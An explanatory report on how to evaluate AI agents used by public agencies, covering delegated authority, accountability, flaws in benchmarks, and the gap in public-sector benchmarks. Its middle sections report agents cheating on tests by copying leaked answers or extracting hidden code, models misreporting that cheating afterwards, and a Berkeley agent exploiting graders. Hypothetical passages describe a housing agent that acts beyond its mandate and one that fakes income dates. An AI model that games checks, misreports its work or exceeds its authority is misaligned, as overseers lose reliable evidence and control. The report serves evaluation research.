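# Evaluating AI agents in public agencies beyond task benchmarks: workflow, authority and accountability

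## What is an AI agent in a public agency, and what is there to evaluate?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, such as a database search or an email account, with limited direction from a person. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Public agencies, from benefits offices to tax authorities, are starting to use agents for work that officials used to do by hand, and they need a way to judge the ones they buy or build. The usual method is a task benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers and buyers use to compare AI systems. A public agency needs to know much more than the score, because its agent will act on real people's cases, within the organisation's own procedures, and under powers that the law gives to the organisation rather than to its software.

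### From drafting to acting

*The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a February 2026 working paper from an expert group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), collects the features that existing definitions cite most often and maps them onto the OECD's older definition of an AI system. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post about the paper on the OECD's AI website, describes AI agents as systems that "perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy", use tools as needed to reach specific goals, and adapt as inputs and contexts change. The post uses "agentic AI" for something larger, generally several coordinated agents that divide a task and work on it for long periods with minimal human supervision.

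In practice, an agent differs from a chatbot in that it can act on a case as well as produce text. For example, a benefits office may have to tell a claimant how much housing support she will receive. With a chatbot, a caseworker looks up the claimant's income, types in the facts, and corrects the draft letter before sending it. An agent reads the claim, checks the income database, updates the claimant's record and sends the letter, quite possibly without anyone looking at the case in between. If the database holds an out-of-date wage, the caseworker can still catch the chatbot's mistake in the draft, but the agent will already have changed the record and sent the letter. The claimant may also receive a wrong payment if another system calculates payments from that record.

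The OECD's definition is imprecise because "a degree of autonomy" could describe many kinds of software. A chatbot that searches a database before it answers is already using a tool. A program that raises every pension by a fixed percentage each April changes thousands of records with nobody watching, but few people would call it an agent, because a programmer fixed each step in advance. The systems that concern a public agency here choose at least some of their own steps, and those steps change things outside the conversation. For an agency that is unsure whether it has bought an agent, finding out what the software can change without a person's involvement is more useful than arguing over the label.

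### Four questions about one letter

Before using the agent on real claims, the housing office would want to know whether it can do the task at all, which is what a benchmark tests. The office or its supplier might invent 500 claims, work out the correct award for each, and run the agent on all of them. This requires a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, runs it on the tasks and records the score. Here the harness would supply a mock income database and a mock letter system, then compare the final record and letter with an answer key. If the agent gets 470 claims right, it scores 94%. A bad score is more informative than a good one, because an agent that failed half of the claims would need no further study. A good score is useful, but it covers only those 500 claims, as written, with the tools the harness supplied.

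To find out whether the service improves, the office has to look beyond the agent to the whole workflow, meaning the linked steps, people and systems through which an agency turns a request into an outcome. For a housing claim, the workflow might run from the application form through the landlord's confirmation of the rent and a fraud check to the first payment, with a telephone line and an appeals team alongside. If claimants wait six weeks mainly because landlords are slow to reply, an agent that writes the letter in one minute instead of twenty will shorten the wait by nineteen minutes. If the letters are harder to understand than the old ones, staff may spend the time saved answering calls about them. The office can only tell whether the service has improved if it has a baseline, a measurement of the workflow from before it introduced the agent.

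Two cases in the OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) show how much an evaluation depends on what the government chooses to measure. Neither system is an agent as the OECD describes it, but the same point applies to agents. Korea has a system that drafts requests for proposals, the documents with which a government invites bids, and the OECD credits it with cutting preparation time by 70%. That figure covers only one step and does not show whether the government now buys anything sooner or better. Brazil's Alice system scans public procurement for signs of fraud and error, and it reportedly cut audit processing time from 400 days to 8. This is much closer to a result for the whole workflow, though it does not show whether the faster audits find as much. Governments seem to forecast benefits more often than they check for them. Only 10 of the 36 countries in the OECD's data report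 measuring the impact of government AI, financial or otherwise, while half say that evidence of *potential* efficiency or savings informs their decisions to adopt it.

An evaluation also has to consider whether the agent was entitled to act as it did. Permission is what the computer systems allow an agent to do, while delegated authority is what the agency has given it the right to do on the agency's behalf, which may be less. Suppose the housing office set up the agent's login by copying a caseworker's, so the agent can change the amount of an award, but managers have approved it only to record incomes and send standard letters. The agent finds an award that is too low and raises it to the correct amount. The claimant is better off, and a benchmark that compares the final record with an answer key would count this as a success. Yet the agent has made a decision that the office had reserved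 for a person, and its next such correction may be wrong. An action outside the agent's delegated authority is a scope violation whether or not the task succeeds. To find one, someone has to compare the steps the agent took with its mandate, which is possible only if the office wrote the mandate down.

Finally, somebody has to answer for the result. A claimant who receives a letter cutting her support will ring the office to ask why. Most theories of accountability share a core meaning, which is a duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Software cannot carry that duty in any useful sense, because it cannot be dismissed by a minister or fined by a court. The duty has to fall on people, and using an agent makes it less obvious which ones. The caseworker never saw the file, the manager approved the agent but not this letter, and the supplier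 may know how the model works but nothing about housing law. If the decision was wrong, the claimant also needs redress, meaning correction or compensation. To provide it, an official must be able to reconstruct what the agent did and reverse it.

An agent can do well on almost any combination of these questions and badly on the rest. It may score well on task tests without reducing waiting times, improve the service while exceeding its mandate, or stay within its mandate and still leave a claimant with nobody who can explain her letter. Most of the answers also depend on the office that uses the agent. Two offices could install the same model, but only one might give it a login with limited access and put a named official in charge. The OECD's post similarly locates part of the value of agentic systems in their interaction with people and institutional processes. A supplier can therefore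 provide evidence about the task from its own tests, but the agency has to produce most of the rest itself.

### How far adoption has gone

According to the OECD, 35 of the 36 member countries it surveyed use AI in at least one area of government, though a single use is enough to count. Germany and the United States did not take part, and the answers cover 2023 and 2024, which is a long time ago for this technology. Adoption has grown fastest in internal processes, from 23 of 33 countries in the previous round to 31 of 36, while adoption in public services rose from 22 of 33 to 27 of 36. Far fewer countries use AI to support policymaking (13 of 36) or oversight (12 of 36). Where governments use generative AI, which produces text and images, the most common purpose is to help public servants with tasks such as drafting and search. In the housing office example, most of this corresponds to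 the caseworker using a chatbot.

The United States publishes its own inventory. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, requires each agency outside defence and intelligence to list its AI "use cases" every year (*Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, 2025). A use case is a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI to advance its work, so the inventory counts purposes rather than pieces of software. It lists 3,611 use cases for 2025.

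Reports of how fast that total grew differ widely. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a 105% rise from 1,757 in 2024, across 56 submitting agencies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives a 69% rise, across 41 agencies with use cases. The two start from different totals for 2024, and Brookings' percentages imply a total of about 2,130. Government Executive's count of 56 may include agencies that use no AI, since they must also report that to the government, which could explain the gap between 56 and 41. Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 use cases to 425, and its spokeswoman told the trade publication FedScoop that the agency had changed what it reported but had not greatly changed what it did (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per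 OMB*).

Not all 3,611 entries are in use. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party reconstruction from the government's own data file, finds 1,040 deployed, 440 in pilots, 1,479 not yet deployed and 314 retired, which leaves 338 with no stage given. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports 1,818 deployed or piloted, which equals the deployed and piloted entries plus those 338. The safer reading is that a little over 1,000 uses, or 29% of the total, were in regular operation.

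Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of these are agents. Analysts have sorted the entries by agency, topic, stage and level of risk, but not by whether the system acts on its own. The inventory form has a multiple-choice field called "AI Classification", whose options the guidance does not list, and a free-text field for the system's outputs, so someone could perhaps estimate the number by reading the raw entries. None of the other fields covers what tools a system can use, which records it can change, or how many steps it takes before a person checks its work, so the form would be of little help to an agency that wanted to know whether other agencies were running agents with access to payment records.

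The reporting rules may also keep some agents out of the total. The Office of Management and Budget lets agencies certify 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively, without listing each one, as long as the use is not "high-impact". Several are harmless drafting aids, but the list also includes finding and booking travel accommodation, managing help-desk tickets, and managing or implementing security controls for information systems, all of which an agent could do from start to finish. An agency that replaced a ticket-sorting tool with an agent that closed the tickets itself could plausibly keep reporting it under the same common use.

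The available substitutes are poor. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that generative AI use cases at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. That category would include agents built on language models, but also every chatbot and summariser. The OECD's post cites a survey on Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, in which nearly half of respondents used agents or planned to. That survey concerns software developers, and the post warns against confusing adoption with maturity. Chatbots are much easier to count. Eric Ueland, a senior official at the budget office, said that over three quarters of the largest federal agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop.

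The inventory holds some information about who is accountable for a system, but only for the 445 systems that agencies class as high-impact. The test for high impact is whether the AI serves as the "principal basis" for a decision or action. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that she found this "extremely narrow". The test fits agents particularly badly because an agent that gathers the evidence and fills in the record before an official signs may well determine the outcome, yet the agency could still argue that the signature was the principal basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's rules, suggested that it would be easier to determine whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

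Of the 445, AI Analytics finds 16 with an established appeals process and 78 with one in progress; 34 are marked as not applicable, and the field is blank for 317. Some of the blanks are legitimate because the guidance requires an answer only for fully deployed uses, and a blank does not mean that no appeals process exists. Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses and found that more than 85% still lacked some of the required information on how the agency manages the risks.

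## How far can a benchmark score be trusted, even for the task it tests?

The housing office's agent scored 94% on its 500 test claims. How well that score reflects its ability to handle similar claims depends on how the office built the test, how it marked the answers, and how the agent arrived at them. In 2026 researchers reported serious faults in all three areas in well-known agent benchmarks, most of which test programming or computer security rather than office work.

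### How a benchmark produces a score

Customer-service agents are a convenient example because they do work fairly close to that of a benefits office. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent in a mock shop or airline, where it talks to a customer played by a second language model, follows written policies, and uses tools to look up or change records. The retail part has 115 tasks, such as cancelling an order or changing an address, and a database of 500 users and 1,000 orders, according to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training such agents. Seven of the agent's 15 tools can change the database.

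A benchmark's designers first write each task, such as helping a customer exchange a pair of shoes, and record what the database should contain afterwards. They also build an environment, here a mock shop and a simulated customer. A harness connects the model to the tools and keeps a log. When the conversation ends, a grader compares the database with the expected contents and marks the task as a pass or a fail. The score is the agent's average pass rate across all the tasks.

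A benchmark score can mislead because of the task, the environment, the harness or the grader. A good agent may fail a task that has a wrong answer key, or instructions that two careful people would read differently. The environment may make the task too easy, for instance if the simulated customer volunteers an order number that a real customer would have to look for, or if somebody left the answers in a folder that the agent can open. The harness also affects the score, because a model with a better search tool, or with permission to take 200 steps instead of 50, may finish tasks that it would otherwise fail. So an agency that installs the same model in its own software is using a different agent from the one in the test. A grader that compares only the final records will pass an agent that opened another customer's account along the way.

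The average can also be less precise than it looks. On 115 tasks, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about plus or minus five and a half points, so a supplier whose agent beats a rival's by three points may have been lucky. On 500 claims, the housing office's 94% has a margin of about two points. These margins account only for chance in which tasks the designers included, not for the other problems.

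### Whether the test measures the ability

The housing office wants to know how competent the agent is at housing claims. Nobody can measure competence directly, the way they can measure height. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the same term. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Formal methods for assessing it come from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things like personality.

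*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) describes several features of a test that bear on its construct validity. Suppose all 500 of the office's invented claims concern tenants with one job and a fixed rent. The test has *face validity*, because it looks like a test of housing claims, but it lacks *content validity*, because it leaves out important parts of the work, such as claims from people who are self-employed or who moved house mid-month. An agent could score 94% on this test and still fail most of the claims that take up much of a caseworker's time.

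Other checks compare the results with something outside the test. If the score reflects skill at housing claims, agents that do well should also do well on a second set of claims written by someone else (*convergent validity*). The agents' ranking should not simply match their ranking on an unrelated test, such as summarising long documents (*discriminant validity*). Ideally, the scores should also track an external standard, such as experienced caseworkers' decisions on real claims (*criterion validity*). These checks take more effort than writing the test because they require other tests and several agents to compare.

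Public benchmarks may not resemble an agency's work, which is a problem of content validity. A benchmark can also mismeasure the ability it is meant to test, if agents pass its tasks without that ability or fail them despite having it.

### When the grader is wrong

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an agent can get a perfect benchmark score without any relevant ability. The team built an agent to exploit the scoring of eight influential benchmarks (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*). It scored 100% on five of them and roughly 100% on a sixth without solving a single task. On the other two, GAIA and OSWorld, it scored about 98% and 73%. The researchers blame a lack of isolation between the agent and the software that scores it.

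The Berkeley team designed its agent to do this, so the result does not show that the leading models earned their scores the same way, only that a score alone cannot rule it out. To check, a buyer would have to know what the agent could reach during the test or read a record of what it did.

Graders can also be wrong when the agent does not exploit them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems from 12 open-source projects, and for about two years it was a standard measure of progress in AI programming. The agent receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and writes a fix. The grader runs tests that the agent has not seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and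 OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. For example, one test required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the agent to add.

OpenAI picked these problems because they were hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If all of these were impossible, an agent could not legitimately score above about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Score differences between the top models would then have been a poor measure of their skill.

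The audit also found that memorization can inflate scores. The problems and their solutions are public, so they end up in models' training data. OpenAI tested models from three companies, including its own, and all of them could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions for certain tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it had judged almost impossible. The benchmark therefore marked some correct work as wrong and gave credit for some memorized answers, and nobody could tell from the score how far the two errors cancelled out.

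OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It then audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents under human supervision identified 200 broken tasks, and engineers working separately identified 249. The faults included overly strict tests, vague or misleading instructions, and tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers gave this last fault as the main one in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%.

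By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark, perhaps because the tests were lax or because it had seen the fix before. OpenAI has an interest in how people measure its models, but both audits count against tests it had promoted, which makes the findings easier to believe.

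Even a sound test may set a lower standard than the people who have to use the work. To examine this, METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI agents, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to review 296 fixes written by five AI models released in 2024 and 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had adopted, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so their judgement was rather noisy. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%.

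With this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the automated ones on average, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some rejections were for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, but in other cases the fix broke other code or did not solve the problem. These results are hard to compare with those of a smaller, earlier METR study, in which its own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. Those tasks were much bigger, with human solutions averaging over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

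The agents in the later study had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a fix after hearing the maintainer's comments. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better work, and newer models may well do better. Similarly, an answer key can confirm that the housing office's letter gives the right award amount, but an experienced caseworker might still refuse to send it.

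### When the agent cheats

Even with a sound task and a careful grader, a score can't be trusted if the agent can get the answer without doing the task as intended. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that falls outside the task's scope or rules. The institute uses the word without implying that the model means to deceive anyone.

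Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) point out that agents can use their tools to cheat on benchmarks. A chatbot answering written questions has few chances to do this, but CAISI found agents searching the web for published solutions to Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, and in some cases copying the secret answer directly.

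Cheating can raise scores substantially. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked every run for cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating overall, and the harshest instruction, which threatened automatic failure, cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, the instructions made cheating more common in four of the models. An earlier official audit had found cheating in only 0.3% of Cybench logs, so a low rate in one group of models may not hold for another.

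In June 2026 METR found that cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had left it without a usable estimate of the model's "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time, not how long the agent can run. The test uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR tested with the same type of harness. On one task it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer.

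METR (2026) normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours).

Each way of counting makes an assumption about what the agent would have done if it had not cheated. Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that the agent could not have solved the tasks honestly, which may understate its ability. Counting them as successes treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. If a supplier published only one of them without explaining the counting rule, the figure would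 be nearly meaningless to customers.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly measures agents' tendency to cheat. Its tasks make clear that the agent should do its own work, but most also contain a trail leading to an answer. In one task, the agent has to produce documents for a client and pass a quality review, and the review logs include the location of a competitor's finished version. Reading or copying the competitor's content counts as cheating, but coming across the trail does not.

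Average scores over ten categories ranged from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Nine of the categories count attempts to cheat, and the tenth measures how far the model shifts its estimates towards the user's opinion. Scores varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With the client documents, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, but Claude Fable 5.1, from the same company, cheated every time. The harness also made a difference. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases with Meta's own harness and in 96.6% with a general-purpose one, while the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra hardly changed.

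It is unclear whether cheating will become more common as agents improve. Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, noticed fewer of the planted clues and acted on fewer of those they noticed. AISI saw no clear link between capability and cheating in its own tests, and suspects that how developers train a model matters more. The low rate for Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest models Phan and colleagues tested, fits that explanation.

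Another test gave lower rates. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published figures of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scores 75% on CheatBench. Both tests place Claude Opus 5.5 far below the other two, the kind of agreement that convergent validity calls for, but they disagree about which of the other two is worse. It seems reasonable to trust a large gap between two agents and ignore the exact percentages. Phan and colleagues add that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted, not that it is honest.

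Evaluators cannot rely on an agent to report its own cheating. All the models in AISI's analysis sometimes attempted to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. AISI has people review the agents' trajectories (the full sequences of steps they took) before it publishes a capability result. This is slow, and AISI acknowledges that it may work less well as models improve.

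An office agent might cheat in a more ordinary way than in these examples. Suppose the housing office's quality check confirms only that every claim has a recent income figure. An agent could pass by copying last month's figure and changing the date, without opening the income database. If the grader applies the same check, the benchmark will count the claim as correct.

### One success or eight

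A typical score describes how often an agent succeeds on a single attempt. Yao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at the same task succeed. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row.

That figure holds only if the agent has the same 90% chance on every task. In practice some tasks are easier than others, and pass^k has to be worked out for each task before taking the average. Three agents can have the same ordinary score and very different values of pass^8:

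| Chance of success on each attempt | Ordinary score | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% |
| 100% on half of the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts, its pass^8, the average chance of completing a task eight times in a row, is at least 43%. Any variation in difficulty between tasks makes it higher, because the easy tasks raise pass^8 by more than the hard ones lower it. Testers can't calculate pass^8 from the ordinary score alone, so they have to run each task several times.

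To estimate pass^k for a task, they run it *n* times, count the *c* successes, and work out what share of all the possible groups of *k* runs contain only successes:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. If an agent succeeds in nine runs out of ten, 36 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 80%. The testers then average the estimates over all tasks.

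When Yao and colleagues published τ-bench in 2024, even leading agents such as those using GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and their pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Those models are long out of date, but the measure is still useful. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses τ-bench to study consistency, partly because errors can build up over its long conversations. The paper lists typical customer service failures, including wrong information, policy breaches and unfinished transactions, that a benefits office would recognise.

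pass^8 measures how often an agent gets the same claim right in all eight attempts, not its chance of getting the next eight claims right. If eight different claims arrive at random, each of the three agents in the table has the same 57% chance of making at least one error. The agents differ in which claims they get wrong. The agent in the bottom row always fails on the same kind of claim, so once the office identifies that kind, a caseworker can take over those claims. The agent in the top row could fail on any claim, so two claimants with identical circumstances could receive different awards, which the office would find hard to defend even if the overall error rate were low.

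### What a benchmark is still good for

Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable. The housing office can run 500 invented claims overnight without putting any claimant's money at risk, give the same claims to three competing agents, and run them again whenever the supplier updates the model. Few other methods could give an answer so quickly. A fixed test can also be inspected. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because anyone can look up its tasks and tests, whereas a buyer usually can't examine a supplier's demonstration this way.

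A benchmark is most useful for ruling out a weak system, such as an agent that fails half of the claims. Before ruling one out, someone should read a sample of the failures, because the SWE-bench audits found many correct answers that the grader had marked wrong. They should also read a sample of the passes, since a weak agent can score well by cheating.

METR similarly concludes from its own findings that people should treat a benchmark score as one piece of evidence. It does not argue that they should stop using benchmarks to compare models. Comparisons are safer than absolute scores in one respect, because a badly written task can hold back every agent. But memorised answers, cheating and the choice of grader may help some agents much more than others. In METR's review, for instance, the maintainers found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, a difference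 that automated tests would not pick up.

The housing office can get a more trustworthy score than a public leaderboard offers, because it can write its own test. If it keeps the claims private, no model will have seen the answers in training. It can store the answer key where the agent cannot reach it, run every claim several times, and have caseworkers read some of the letters and trajectories. If the agent still scored 94%, the office would have good evidence that the agent can process claims like those 500.

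## Do existing benchmarks test the work and duties of public agencies?

Inventing 500 claims and working out the right answer to each takes time, so the housing office might prefer to use an existing test. The test's tasks would have to resemble the office's own, and its results would have to cover more than the number of right answers. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) searched more than 1,300 research papers for such benchmarks in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*. None met all of their criteria.

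### What a public-sector benchmark should contain

Rystrøm and colleagues drew their criteria from seven theories about how organisations work and adopt new technology, most of them from research on government. Each theory had to have more than 300 citations, have been used in research on public-sector AI, and add something to the other six. One theory, from labour economics, treats a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which machines can take over. Another describes how officials who once dealt with citizens face to face came to work through computer screens, until software made most of the decisions in some services.

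Several of the theories divide an organisation's work into tasks and then combine them into processes. A benchmark should therefore be *process-based*, with tasks that depend on one another. Suppose the housing agent misreads a payslip, calculates an award from the wrong income, and then sends a well-written letter. A benchmark that tests these steps separately, and supplies the right income for the calculation, would pass the agent on two of the three tasks, even though the claimant would get the wrong award.

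A benchmark should also be *realistic*. Each task has to be work that people actually do, with the usual tools and constraints, and the mix of tasks has to match the job. Public servants spend only a small part of their time on decisions that call for discretion, so a benchmark consisting only of such decisions would leave out most of their work. Rystrøm and colleagues cite research on two well-known failures, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and MIDAS, a system Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. Researchers often blame these failures on too much attention to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it.

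The tasks should also be *specific to the public sector*, or at least subject to the same requirements as public-sector work. Agencies face unusually strict rules on fair procedure and documentation. These rules may make some tasks harder for an agent, but they may also help, since a well-documented procedure may be easier to automate.

The remaining criteria concern the results a benchmark reports. Every benchmark measures overall performance in some way, such as by a success rate, but Rystrøm and colleagues want at least two more measures. One is *cost*, because some agents can cost orders of magnitude more to run than others. The other is *fairness*, because a good overall score can hide a high error rate for one group of people. They leave open what counts as fair. It may mean equal performance for every group in some settings, and a minimum standard for every group in others. They also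 considered robustness, meaning how well an agent copes with changed conditions, but dropped it because papers defined it in too many ways.

### What the search found

Rystrøm and colleagues searched a preprint server and the proceedings of major AI conferences for the words "LLM", "benchmark" and "agent". They found 1,312 papers, too many to read closely, so they had a language model label each paper against the criteria. They also labelled 54 papers themselves, with two people reading each one, and used the results to improve the model's instructions over three rounds.

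Screening left 518 papers that introduced a benchmark for agents. The published percentages are shares of these 518, not of the original 1,312. The model classified 308 of the benchmarks as realistic, and 94 of those were also process-based. Only eight of the 94 concerned public-sector work, and none of the eight reported both cost and fairness.

Few benchmarks of any kind report cost or fairness. Cost appears in 20.7% of the papers, fairness in 1.9% (about ten papers), and neither in 77.6%. Only one benchmark, a multilingual test of web browsing, reports both.

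Even the eight public-sector benchmarks would be of little use to a housing office. Rystrøm and colleagues cite six of them, which cover courts, climate finance, logistics and security, but not benefits, taxes or permits. The titles of three of the six describe a new AI system, such as an assistant for people who manage ship traffic, rather than a test, so the model may have applied the label "benchmark" too loosely.

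### How far to trust the count

The researchers labelled 54 of the papers themselves, which gives some idea of the model's accuracy. The table shows how closely their labels match the model's, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100% for perfect agreement and 0% for agreement no better than chance. By convention, anything above 60% counts as at least moderate agreement.

| Criterion | Share of the 518 papers that met it | Agreement between model and experts | "Yes" rate, experts | "Yes" rate, model |
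|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process-based | 22.6% | 29.2% | 8.8% | 27.3% |
| Realistic | 59.5% | 57.7% | 46.9% | 63.6% |
| Public sector | 2.1% | 79.3% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Cost | 20.7% | 100% | 8.1% | 6.1% |
| Fairness | 1.9% | 78.5% | 8.8% | 9.1% |

The model's labels barely matched the experts' on which benchmarks were process-based, and the model applied that label about three times as often. Rystrøm and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement but argue that it does not threaten their conclusion, because the experts were generally stricter than the model and so wouldn't find a complete benchmark where the model found none.

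This argument holds for the process-based and realistic labels, but the model was stricter than the experts about public-sector work and cost. It may therefore have excluded some public-sector benchmarks that an expert would have kept. The gap is hard to interpret because it amounts to four or five papers at most, and the researchers chose the 54 papers to include examples of every category rather than at random. The table also reports perfect agreement on cost but different rates for the model and the experts, so the two comparisons probably cover slightly different sets of papers. It is unclear whether the model was too strict or too lenient overall.

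The finding that no benchmark met every criterion probably holds, since only one paper reported both cost and fairness. It is also less surprising than it sounds, because if the five properties were unrelated, the expected number of papers with all five would be about 0.006 out of 518. The low rates for public-sector work and fairness are more informative. The count of eight is less reliable, because the model probably classified too many benchmarks as process-based and may have classified too many as irrelevant to government. A search of research papers would also miss any test that an agency built for its own use and never published.

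A gap in the criteria themselves matters more to a public agency. They don't require a benchmark to check whether an agent stayed within its delegated authority, or whether an official could later explain and reverse what it did. A benchmark could meet every criterion and still give full marks to the housing agent that raised an award without approval. Rystrøm and colleagues describe their criteria as a minimum, and they warn that agents make many small discretionary decisions, such as which evidence to put in a file, which can undermine an organisation's legitimacy.

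### Why programming dominates

Benchmarks also neglect work outside the public sector. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with the US labour market. The study used a language model to match benchmark tasks to the occupations and skills in a government database, and human checkers agreed with its matches about 90% of the time.

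The benchmarks concentrate heavily on computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of US workers, and within it mainly on programming. Management accounts for only 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although most tasks in both fields are digital. Wang and colleagues sorted tasks by occupation, not by employer, so their figures don't show how much government work the benchmarks cover. But agencies employ many managers and lawyers, and the benchmarks include little of their work.

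Both groups of researchers suspect that convenience is the cause. A programming task is easy to state, and software can check the answer. A meeting with an angry landlord is much harder to score, as is a decision whose effects appear only a year later.

General office benchmarks can still help. WorkArena tests whether agents can do common office tasks through a web browser, and Rystrøm and colleagues mention it as a benchmark of abilities that matter in government too. An agent that did badly on it would be a poor choice for the housing office. However, by Wang and colleagues' measure, WorkArena's 16,833 tasks cover only 22% of the skills in the database, while the 220 tasks in GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, cover 58.5%.

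### How quickly scores go out of date

A benchmark score describes only the agents tested, and newer agents may be much better. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid freelance work, shows how quickly agents can improve. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, with a median price of $200 and a median working time of 11.5 hours. The "automation rate" is the share of projects where human evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's, by the standard of what a reasonable client would accept.

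When the index launched in 2025, the best agent automated six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Less than a year later, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. By October 2026, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic succeeded about a fifth of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

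Part of the increase came from a better test set-up. The early agents could spend up to $30 on each project. The later ones had $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised their work before they submitted it. The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results, so the figures don't show how much of the increase was due to the models. This matters less to an agency buying an agent, because it could also use a better set-up and a bigger budget.

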